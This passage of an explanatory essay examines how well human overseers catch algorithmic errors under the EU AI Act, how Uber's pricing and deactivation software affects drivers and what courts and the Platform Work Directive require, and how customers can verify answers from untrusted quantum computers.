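With 100 wrong recommendations, the right-hand side is 9, so she must reject wrong recommendations more than nine times as often as right ones, but she rejects them only six times as often. If she still rejects 5 percent of the right ones, she must reject more than 45 percent of the wrong ones. If she still rejects 30 percent of the wrong ones, she must reject fewer than 3.3 percent of the right ones.

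The same overseer can be valuable or harmful depending on the system.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors after her review | Ratio c / f needed to reduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 + 49 = 63 | more than 49 |
| 100 | 70 + 45 = 115 | more than 9 |
| 300 | 210 + 35 = 245 | more than 2.3 |

The overseer improves a poor system but makes a good one worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An overseer who rejected 45 percent of them regardless of whether they were right would leave 55 of those errors in place and add 405 new ones, for a total of 460. The JRC's professionals went against even the strongest advice roughly that often.

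Errors often differ in seriousness, but a count treats them all the same. If each wrong recommendation would cut off a family's benefits, and each correct one that is overturned means an extra phone call for the office, correcting 30 errors of the first kind is easily worth adding 45 of the second. The total also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. An overseer could reduce the total by correcting mostly the errors that hurt people like herself, and the JRC's professionals did prefer applicants of their own nationality.

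### Where people have caught a machine's mistakes

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the computer to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but besides the score they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

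In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Software sorted the X-ray images by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decisions. Compared with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every image, radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do. Final results in January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than under the usual practice. The trial shows that skilled people can work well with software, but it had no group with software alone, so it can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists corrected.

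Results like these are not typical. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone had outperformed the AI. The arithmetic would lead us to expect this, because a person who knows more than the system can better tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones.

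### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include recruitment software as well as credit scoring. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
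- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The wording about automation bias shows that legislators knew of the problem, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. The JRC's researchers told professionals that a system discriminated, and its advice still influenced them. The duty is also hard to enforce because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, proving undue influence requires knowing what the right decision would have been. That is difficult where an employer and a software maker understand fairness differently, and for now expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof.

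The Omnibus amendments that postponed these duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original starting date. The duties will now apply to recruitment and credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

### Whether such rules do more harm than good

In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, published a critique of 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight legitimises flawed systems. An agency can answer every objection to a faulty or unjust algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an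 algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead.

His opponents can reply that this is an argument only against bad oversight. The hotline staff had useful information and some authority to act on it, and pilots have training and practice. A person can also provide benefits that an error count doesn't measure. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Somebody who has lost her benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to a person.

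The reply is right that oversight can work, but an organisation then has to show that its own oversight does. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an employer could formally comply while using a reviewer who makes the results worse. The JRC's researchers recommend giving overseers guidance on when to override a system, recording their reasons, and checking both the software's recommendations and the final decisions for bias.

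An employer could measure most of this fairly easily. It could slip files with known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and calculate how often the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations and how often right ones. To look for discrimination, it could give different reviewers the same application with only the name and gender changed. But Gaudeul and colleagues warn that an organisation's own checks can fail if its habits are biased, so an outsider should see the results too.

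## Uber's pay and dispatch software and its drivers

Uber, an American company whose app lets passengers order rides from drivers who use their own cars, is probably the best-known example of algorithmic management. Its software sets the pay for a trip and offers the trip to a driver. No supervisor looks at the offer first, whereas the recruiters in the JRC's experiment could ignore the software's advice.

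### What the software decides and what the driver sees

Uber's software collects requests for a few seconds and matches them to drivers as a batch, so the nearest driver doesn't always get the trip. Suppose driver A is one minute from passenger 1 and two minutes from passenger 2, while driver B is two minutes from passenger 1 and nine from passenger 2. If A picks up passenger 1 and B picks up passenger 2, their waits total ten minutes. If the drivers swap passengers, the total is four. The swap is sensible, but A sees a nearby trip go to another driver and doesn't know why.

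Uber drivers' pay used to be easier to understand. When Uber came to Britain, the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. A year later, Uber's chief executive told investors that the aim was to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how drivers behave. The Guardian reported that unions feared Uber would identify drivers who accept low pay and offer them less, though nobody outside the company has shown that it does.

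Uber also uses software to detect signs of fraud. If the software flags a driver, Uber may deactivate his account, and he can no longer work through the app.

Drivers offered a trip see the pay and an outline of the route, and have a few seconds to accept. They do not see what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids them to ask. An offer of £10 looks the same whether the passenger is paying £12, of which Uber keeps about 17 percent, or £20, of which it keeps half. Since about the start of 2025, Uber has shown drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each fare.

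### What 258 drivers' records show

The best independent evidence comes from drivers who used data protection law to get copies of their records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for people who work through apps, requested the records for them.

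Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to accept a trip, but Uber pays them only from when they accept a trip until they drop the passenger off.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |
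| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract fuel, insurance or repairs. Hourly pay fell by 14 percent under the tribunal's definition of working time and by 3 percent under Uber's, so most of the loss came from longer waiting time. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were driving to or carrying a passenger for about 60 percent of their logged-in time before the change and 53 percent after it. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

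Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The drivers who earned more accepted a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered.

Uber's mean share stayed at 25 percent partly because on some trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It took larger shares of the more expensive fares. Suppose Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare, or 10 percent, and £12 of a £30 fare, or 40 percent. The mean of the two percentages is 25, but Uber has kept £13 of the £40 the passengers paid, which is 32.5 percent. Under the old commission it would have kept £10.

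This may help explain why, according to the study, the amount Uber had left after paying the driver rose from £8.47 for each hour on a trip in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24, an increase of 38 percent. That money has to cover Uber's other costs, so it is not profit. The study does not mention adjusting these figures for inflation, and British prices rose by about a fifth or more between the two periods, so the real increase was probably much smaller.

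Binns and colleagues also tested whether experienced drivers could still guess what a trip would pay, by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in another. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on those from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. The researchers conclude that much of what drivers had learned may no longer help them. This is doubtful, because in the same table a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024. The −54 may reflect a problem with the model or the data as much as a change in pay. A model trained on 2023 also predicted 2024 well, so drivers could presumably learn the new pattern in time.

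### How far the study can be trusted

The sample is small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer. The researchers also had no usable fare data between February 2022 and February 2023, so their comparison of Uber's share leaves out the year before the change.

More seriously, the study cannot show what caused the fall in pay. The drivers blamed some of the extra waiting on a recruitment drive that had put thousands of new drivers on the road. Extra drivers cost Uber very little, since it does not pay them for waiting, and they let passengers get a car sooner. The extra waiting would have reduced hourly pay under the old commission too.

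The publicity was less careful than the research. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), said that dynamic pricing had led to lower earnings, but the researchers say their design cannot establish this. Newspapers reported Uber's share as 29 percent without explaining that this was the median. Worker Info Exchange estimated that British drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year. According to TaxiPoint, it based this on a worldwide rise in Uber's commission from 20 to 30 percent, but the British records show no such rise in the mean commission.

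Uber rejected the findings. When the press earlier reported shares as high as 47 percent, its spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The study's stable mean supports his claim, at least for these drivers. Uber also calculates its share differently from the study, leaving out discounts to passengers and charges such as London's congestion fee. But a stable mean doesn't much help a driver decide whether to accept a particular trip, and more than half of the drivers in the study averaged less than the 75 percent of the fare that drivers used to receive.

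### The Amsterdam rulings

Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so drivers from other countries have sued it there. In 2021 a lower court rejected a claim that Uber had dismissed drivers by algorithm. Drivers' requests for their data also failed in part because they were not specific enough. A critic quoted in *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry* pointed out that the drivers needed access because they did not know what data the company held. Seema Misra's lawyers had much the same problem with Horizon.

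On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It ruled in three cases, all of which Worker Info Exchange supported:

- Four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. There had been no personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.
- Six British drivers wanted information on how Uber matched drivers to trips, set prices and calculated ratings.
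- Drivers for Ola, a rival company, asked about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on them, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* records in its summary of that case.

The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The drivers were therefore entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court considered their review little more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions.

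Uber did not comply fully. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that it owed €584,000 in penalties over two of the deactivated drivers, one British and one Portuguese, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. Uber had described how its staff reviewed suspicious accounts but not what made the software flag an account, so a driver could not tell whether the suspicion was based on a mistake.

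These were valuable victories, but winning the information they had asked for did not by itself give the deactivated drivers their accounts back. Data can also be hard to use. Uber typically answered a request with 40 to 45 files, and it left out the trip numbers that would have linked each fare to the driver's payment. The Oxford researchers had to match fares to payments by the time of day, which few drivers could have done alone.

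### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Platform Work Directive, requires governments to pass laws under which companies that organise work through apps and websites must provide much of what those drivers had to sue for. Most of its rules on software protect self-employed people as well as employees.

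Article 9 requires a company to tell workers in writing which decisions its software makes or supports, the main factors in those decisions and how much each one matters. Workers must get this information by their first day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. The directive expressly counts the pricing of individual jobs among these decisions, but it does not expressly require the company to reveal what the customer paid, and it does not limit the company's share. A Colorado law goes further on disclosure by requiring ride-hailing companies to give drivers information about the fare before they accept a trip.

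Software may still recommend suspending or dismissing someone, but under Article 10 a human must make the decision. A hurried employee could approve whatever the software suggests, so the directive's conditions are important. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to overrule it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. The AI Act's article on human oversight doesn't include this protection from punishment.

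Under Article 11, a worker can also ask for an explanation of any decision the software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. The company must give written reasons for a suspension, dismissal or refusal to pay by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

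A company must consult workers' representatives before it introduces such software or changes it substantially, but it can then do as it planned. The representatives can hire an expert, and the company must pay for one if it has more than 250 workers in the country. They must also take part in a check, at least every two years, of how the software's decisions affect workers. The right to consultation covers only employees' representatives, so a company whose drivers are all self-employed could avoid it.

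This makes a driver's legal status important. Under Article 5, courts must presume that a driver is an employee if the facts show that the company directs and controls the work, and the company then has to prove otherwise. Those facts include the company's use of software to organise the work.

### Four countries on time

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

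The position is a little better than it looks from a count of four. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give employee status to people who work through apps. Spain has presumed employment since 2021 and Belgium since 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. But some large countries are far behind. Germany was among eight countries that had not even published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), although its upper house had asked the government for a bill in September.

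The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in putting a directive into national law, and in 2025 this cost Germany €34 million over a different directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have already asked for parts to be rewritten. The main provisions of the Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). But Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection for workers in other industries.

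### Can someone who is free to log off be dominated?

On Pettit's definition, Uber dominates its drivers to the extent that it can interfere in their choices at will and with impunity. It changed how it pays them without needing their real agreement, since they had to accept the new terms to keep working. One driver told the researchers that they accepted "because we do not have any other option". Another said that when he challenged Uber about its share of a fare, the company told him he had accepted the price in advance, then blocked him.

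Drivers also adjust their behaviour to how they think the software will respond. One driver said he turned down two trips, got no offers for a while and wondered whether the system was withholding them. "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not," he concluded. The study did not establish whether Uber's software punishes refusals this way. He could not find out, so he behaved as if it did, much like the slave who watches his master's mood.

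Unlike the slave, who cannot leave, an Uber driver can stop work at any moment without asking anyone, turn down a trip and keep a rival app such as Bolt open on the same phone. Few employees have as much freedom over their hours. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that competition can protect people from domination, because a company that treats workers badly will lose them. If every driver could move to an equally good app without losing anything, Uber would have little power over pay, even if it kept its formula secret.

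In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson writes that saying bosses are not dictators because workers can quit is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison fits a worker who would lose his home if he quit, but switching to another app is much easier than emigrating.

So the answer depends on how much a particular driver would lose by leaving. A driver who owns his car and works Saturdays for extra money can delete the app with little loss. Suppose another driver rents a car for £250 a week. At £19.06 an hour, he has to be logged in for about 13 hours to cover the rent, not counting fuel. Logging off does not protect him much, because he still owes the rent. He can try another app, but it may use similar software, and he would start there without the ratings he has built up. The directive gives workers a right to take their ratings with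 them, but it does not require a rival app to use them.

Opaque pay also weakens competition between the apps. When Uber paid a fixed rate per mile, a driver could quickly compare it with a rival's. Now he would have to drive for both companies for weeks and keep careful records, and the comparison could still be wrong if either company changed its formula in the meantime.

Many of Uber's full-time drivers are therefore dominated to some degree, though less than the subpostmasters were. British law guarantees them a minimum wage for at least part of their time. When Uber suspects a driver of fraud, it closes his account, whereas the Post Office prosecuted people. Closing an account is still Uber's most worrying power, since it can end a driver's income over a suspicion he cannot answer. The directive deals with that power better than with the power over pay, because a driver may get a good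 explanation of his rate and still have no say in it. Philosophers in Pettit's tradition who write about work tend to rely more on giving workers a say than on their freedom to quit. *Radical labour republicanism* (2025) describes giving workers an institutional voice as central to their approach.

### Understanding as part of freedom

In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh thinks that drivers would need to know how Uber's software worked even if Uber paid every driver fairly and closed only the accounts of fraudsters. In her earlier defence of a right to explanation, she argued that people need explanations to plan and to contest decisions. Here she argues that explanations are also valuable apart from any such use.

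Vredenburgh imagines a society in which an algorithm distributes benefits and burdens with perfect justice but is too complex for anyone to understand. An infallible oracle has told people that the society is just, but they cannot see why. She thinks something is still wrong, and explains it with an idea from Hegel. To be fully free, people must live under institutions that secure their freedom, and be able to recognise this and accept their own part in those institutions for good reasons. If the institutions are bad, people need to know that too, just as it is better to find out that a friend is only pretending. People who cannot tell whether their institutions are good or bad are alienated, even if nobody is treating them unjustly.

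An Uber driver who does not know what the passenger paid cannot tell whether his deal is fair, so he has no sound basis for deciding whether to stay loyal, look for another job or join a union.

One could object that nobody fully understands how markets set wages either, so on this view almost everyone is alienated. Vredenburgh accepts that markets are opaque and takes this as another reason people need explanations. She asks only that explanations be available, not that every worker understand the economy. That makes her claim more reasonable but leaves it unclear how much Uber would have to disclose. Many drivers would also sensibly prefer an extra pound an hour to any explanation. Her argument shows that the extra pound would not give them everything they lack, but not that they would be wrong to prefer it.

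Vredenburgh believes that isolating workers from one another and controlling them closely does more to keep them from understanding their work than the complexity of the software does. The British study supports her on isolation. Each driver had seen only his own offers, and what had happened to Uber's share became clear only when 258 of them pooled their records. Article 20 of the directive would make pooling records easier, because it requires companies to give workers a private way to contact one another that the companies may not monitor. Drivers in London will not benefit, since the United Kingdom has left the EU.

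## Checking the answers of a quantum computer that nobody can inspect

An Uber driver could check his pay if Uber gave him the fare and the formula, but someone who rents time on a quantum computer may know every step of her calculation and still have no way to check the result. Quantum computers are most useful on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, so she cannot repeat the work on a machine she trusts. Nobody can watch the calculation either, because measuring the qubits midway disrupts it. Most customers reach the machine over the internet and have to treat it as an untrusted server. A wrong answer could come from a dishonest operator or from noise, which still affects every quantum computer.

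### Easy and hard answers to check

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that splits a large number into its prime factors. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer can check the answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors together. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts factoring with calculating the spectrum of a molecule. The only way to check a calculated spectrum may be to measure the real one, which can also be difficult.

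A customer could run her calculation again on a second quantum computer. That helps if the right answer comes out nearly every time, but not if the correct output is different on every run. Even when the answer is repeatable, both machines might make the same systematic error. She could also simulate the quantum computer on an ordinary one. This is always possible in principle, but each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so the simulation soon becomes impractical.

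### Buying random numbers from a stranger

Random numbers are hard to check because the right output should be different every time. Lotteries need them, and courts can use them to select juries. A dishonest seller could supply digits he calculated last week with a secret formula, and the buyer would have no practical way to tell them from fresh ones. Nobody can rule this out with ordinary computers alone.

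Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, describe an experiment that does rule it out, under certain assumptions. Most of the team worked for the bank JPMorganChase or for Quantinuum, whose 56-qubit H2-1 quantum computer played the untrusted server. They adapted a proposal by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Shih-Han Hung, who joined the experiment. The customer sets the server a task that only a quantum computer can finish in time and whose output has to be random:

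1. From a secret seed of 32 random bits, the customer's computer generates thousands of challenge circuits. Each is a list of operations on 56 qubits, with ten layers of operations on pairs of qubits and randomly chosen operations on single qubits in between.
2. The customer sends the circuits in batches of 30 or 40 and starts a clock. The server has to run each circuit once and return the 56 bits it measures.
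3. If a batch takes longer than 2.5 seconds per circuit, the customer discards it. The answers she keeps must have taken no more than 2.2 seconds each on average.
4. She picks some of the answers at random, and supercomputers calculate how likely each circuit was to produce the answer that the server gave. These probabilities determine a score.
5. If the score is high enough, she puts all the answers through a program that condenses partly random bits into a smaller number of almost perfectly random ones.

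The score compares the probabilities of the returned answers with those of random guesses. Imagine a circuit with only two qubits that gives 00 half the time, 01 and 10 a quarter of the time each, and never 11. There are four possible answers, so

score = 4 × (average probability of the returned answers) − 1

A perfect quantum computer returns 00 half the time and one of the less likely answers otherwise. The average probability of its answers is ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = ⅜, and its score is 0.5. A server that guesses at random scores 0. But a server that calculates the probabilities on an ordinary computer and always returns 00 scores 1, which beats the perfect quantum computer without supplying any randomness. The time limit is meant to stop this kind of cheating.

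For the experiment's circuits, the formula has 2⁵⁶ in place of 4. A perfect quantum computer would score about 1 and a guesser about 0. Real machines make errors, so they score between the two. The score also estimates a machine's fidelity, which measures how close it comes to the perfect calculation.

H2-1 took 2.154 seconds per answer on average. The customer kept 30,010 answers and had 1,522 of them checked, about 5 percent. The score was 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3.

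Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly. A cheat could stop the simulation early, but its fidelity would fall in proportion. In 2.2 seconds, Frontier could reach a fidelity of only about 2 percent (2.2/100), far below what H2-1 achieved.

A cleverer cheat would run some of the circuits honestly and fake the rest. The researchers allowed for a cheat with a perfect quantum computer and four times Frontier's computing power. They calculated that it would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing with fewer than 1,297 honest answers. Each honest answer guarantees 55 bits of randomness, so 1,297 of them guarantee 71,335 bits. After subtracting 22 bits as a statistical allowance, the researchers certified 71,313. The raw answers contained almost 1.7 million bits, so the customer could count on randomness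 equal to only about 4 percent of the bits she received, even if an honest machine had supplied much more.

The check also required an enormous amount of computation. Simulating one circuit takes 90 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the supercomputers together reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, checking 1,522 circuits takes about 35 hours, and checking all 30,010 would have taken four weeks. H2-1 had produced all 30,010 answers in about 18 hours. Very few organisations could afford that much computing, so most people who bought a ticket for a lottery drawn with such numbers would have to trust somebody else's check.

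### What the experiment assumed about a cheat

The guarantee covers only certain ways of cheating. Liu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest server decides in advance which circuits to run honestly, runs each of those only once, and fakes the others with the best simulation methods known. They also had to assume a limit on the server's computing power. If that limit is six times Frontier's power instead of four, the amount they could certify at the same confidence level falls to almost nothing.

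Another assumption was that the server did not influence which answers the customer kept. She submitted 60,952 circuits and kept only about half of the answers, because she discarded a batch without penalty whenever it ran late or the machine reported a failure. A dishonest server could report a failure whenever it could not fake a batch well enough.

All of this depends on nobody finding a much faster way to fake the answers. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) describes the mathematical assumption behind Aaronson and Hung's proposal as novel and non-standard. In 2019 Google announced that its quantum computer had outperformed ordinary computers on a task of the same kind. According to *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling* (2026), researchers have since used ordinary computers to produce samples for Google's circuits with a comparable score. A shortcut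 to roughly right answers would mainly help the cheat, whereas the customer could also use a faster way to simulate circuits exactly for checking, which would cancel out the cheat's gain.

The mathematician Gil Kalai has long doubted that useful quantum computers are possible. In *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2025) argue that certified randomness of this kind cannot be trusted. They point out that claims about large circuits often extrapolate from small ones, which are easier to check. This objection is weaker here than against earlier experiments, because the supercomputers calculated the score for full-size circuits. Kalai and his colleagues also warn that a dishonest supplier could pass off ordinary simulations as quantum results. The time limit is supposed to prevent that, so the disagreement is about how fast a cheat could run the simulations.

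An honest run had about an even chance of failing the check, because the thresholds were so close to H2-1's expected performance. A customer would therefore have needed more evidence than a failed check to show that the operator had cheated. The researchers said that their assumptions and the low output, about one bit per second, ruled out immediate commercial use.

A second experiment, reported in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), addressed several of these weaknesses using 64 qubits of Quantinuum's newer Helios machine. The customer sent each circuit one layer at a time and held back the final instruction, which told the server whether to measure each qubit directly or apply a Hadamard gate first. The answer arrived 30 milliseconds later on average. The researchers have evidence, though no proof,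 that a cheating server could do little useful simulation before receiving the final instruction.

This time the customer sent 23,651 circuits and discarded nothing, counting the 53 late answers as failures. The score, based on 11,961 checked answers, rose to 0.586. The researchers also considered a cheat that could carry out any quantum computation, as long as it treated each circuit as a sealed unit and ran it only once. But the customer still needed a supercomputer, and the researchers expect checking to require a prohibitive amount of computation beyond 80 qubits.

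### Hiding tests among the real questions

A customer can check a quantum computer's answers without a supercomputer if she already knows some of them. Like the homeowner testing her surveyor, she can mix questions she knows the answers to in with the rest, as long as the server cannot pick them out. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to quantum calculations with a yes-or-no answer.

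Suppose the customer prepares 20 circuits, ten for her real calculation and ten as tests. She secretly tosses a coin for each circuit and, if it lands heads, adds a step that reverses the answer, so that real and test circuits both give "yes" about half the time. She scrambles all 20 so that the server cannot tell them apart, and sends them in random order. When the answers come back, she undoes the reversals and accepts the result only if all the test answers are right and the ten real answers agree.

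To make her accept a false result, the server has to falsify all ten real answers and none of the tests. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten circuits out of 20, so a server that guesses which ones are real has a one in 184,756 chance of success. With 40 circuits, the chance is less than one in 100 billion.

The difficult part is the scrambling, because nobody has managed to base a method for it on standard cryptographic assumptions. Gheorghiu and colleagues only propose a route to one. Earlier researchers tried less rigorous ways of hiding a known answer inside a quantum circuit, but in most cases others soon recovered the answer with ordinary computers. Some older protocols work without scrambling, but they require the customer to have a small quantum device to prepare single qubits and send them to the server.

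### Mahadev's protocol

In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev found a way for a customer with only an ordinary computer to check any yes-or-no quantum calculation. The quantum server first prepares a history state, which combines the starting state of the calculation with the state after each step. If the customer had a trusted measuring device, she could receive this state and detect a wrong step by measuring some qubits directly and others after a Hadamard gate. Since she has no such device, Mahadev's protocol makes the server do the measuring without letting it choose the results.

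For a single qubit with amplitudes a and b, the main steps are:

1. The customer sends the server a function f that gives each output y for exactly two inputs, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so that f(0, x₀) = f(1, x₁) = y. She keeps a secret key, without which nobody can find both inputs.
2. The server uses its qubit as the first part of the input and applies f to a mixture of all possible values of x. It measures only the output and sends y to the customer. It is left with a combination of (0, x₀) with amplitude a and (1, x₁) with amplitude b.
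3. The customer tells the server to apply a Hadamard gate to everything it still holds, measure it and report the result.

After the second step, the server can no longer alter the qubit in a controlled way, because it would need both x₀ and x₁ to do so. It learns nothing useful from the bits it reports in the third step. The customer can use her key to find x₀ and x₁, then work out from the bits what measuring the original qubit after a Hadamard gate would have given.

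When she wants to measure a qubit directly, she sends a function that has only one input for each output. She can then work out from y alone whether the qubit was 0 or 1. The server cannot distinguish the two kinds of function, so it cannot determine which measurement it is making. Sometimes she instead asks for an input that gives y, to check that the server is following the procedure.

The protocol is secure only if the server cannot break the customer's functions. A large enough quantum computer could break functions based on factoring by running Shor's algorithm. Mahadev instead used a problem called learning with errors, finding secret numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but with errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a fast method, even for a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that no such method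 exists.

### Using an untrusted server as one's own computer

Mahadev's check destroys the state it tests. This is a problem if the customer wants a random sample or wants to continue from the state she has just checked, but not if she wants a yes or no, because she can repeat the calculation and take the majority answer. In 2022 Kai-Min Chung and colleagues proposed that the server commit to many copies, and that the customer test all but one and use the last. With 100 copies, a single bad one has a one in 100 chance of escaping testing, which is too high for most cryptography.

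*How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* (Yael Tauman Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) describes a gentler test, which leaves an honest server's quantum state almost unchanged. The server proves that it could give measurement results the customer would accept, without reporting them. Someone can therefore prove that they hold a quantum state that cannot be copied, such as a quantum access pass, and keep it for the next time.

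In October 2026 the same three researchers went much further. In *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash*, Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026) prove that a customer with an ordinary computer can use an untrusted quantum server much as if it were her own machine. She can choose a calculation without revealing it to the server's owner. She can also store quantum data on the server, hidden from its owner, and continue with it later. If the server tampers with her work, she will almost certainly notice. But the protocol cannot force the server to finish, so the owner can still switch it off partway through.

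This result also assumes that learning with errors is hard. Its security guarantee is slightly weaker than the strongest kind, but good enough for many uses. According to a footnote, ChatGPT 6 produced a claimed construction of the piece needed to strengthen it, which the researchers are still evaluating. Much like their imagined customer, they have to check an answer from a machine, although a mathematical proof at least gives them every step.

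None of these protocols is close to practical use. According to Menssen and colleagues, one of the simplest cryptographic tests, which shows only that a machine is a quantum computer, needs about 1,000 logical qubits and five million operations of a demanding kind. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits, which can number in the hundreds, that work together to correct errors. The circuits in the first randomness experiment used 56 physical qubits and 280 operations on pairs of qubits. Menssen and colleagues think some useful algorithms that need between a million and a billion operations might run within five years. Many of these researchers build quantum computers, so their estimate is probably optimistic. Checking a useful calculation with Mahadev's protocol would take a larger machine than the calculation alone.

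### A correct answer to the wrong question

These protocols check whether the server followed the customer's instructions, not whether the instructions were correct. If the Post Office had run Horizon on a quantum server, Mahadev's protocol could have confirmed that the server ran the software as written, even though the software counted a single £8,000 pouch from Dalmellington four times.

Checking an answer also doesn't explain it. A chemist might verify that one molecule binds to a protein more strongly than another without learning which feature of the molecule makes the difference. She could find out by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the calculation, but that is a separate piece of research.

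The people affected by an answer may be unable to check it. In Mahadev's protocol, only the customer has the secret key. If a bank used a quantum server to score loan applicants, the bank could check the server, but an applicant would have to trust the bank. Gheorghiu and colleagues describe a version that anyone could check, but it depends on the same unsolved scrambling problem. Even with that version, the applicant would learn only that the server had applied the bank's formula correctly. She would still need an explanation of the formula, and somebody at the bank with the power to correct a mistake in her data.

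### Does quantum computing make opacity worse?

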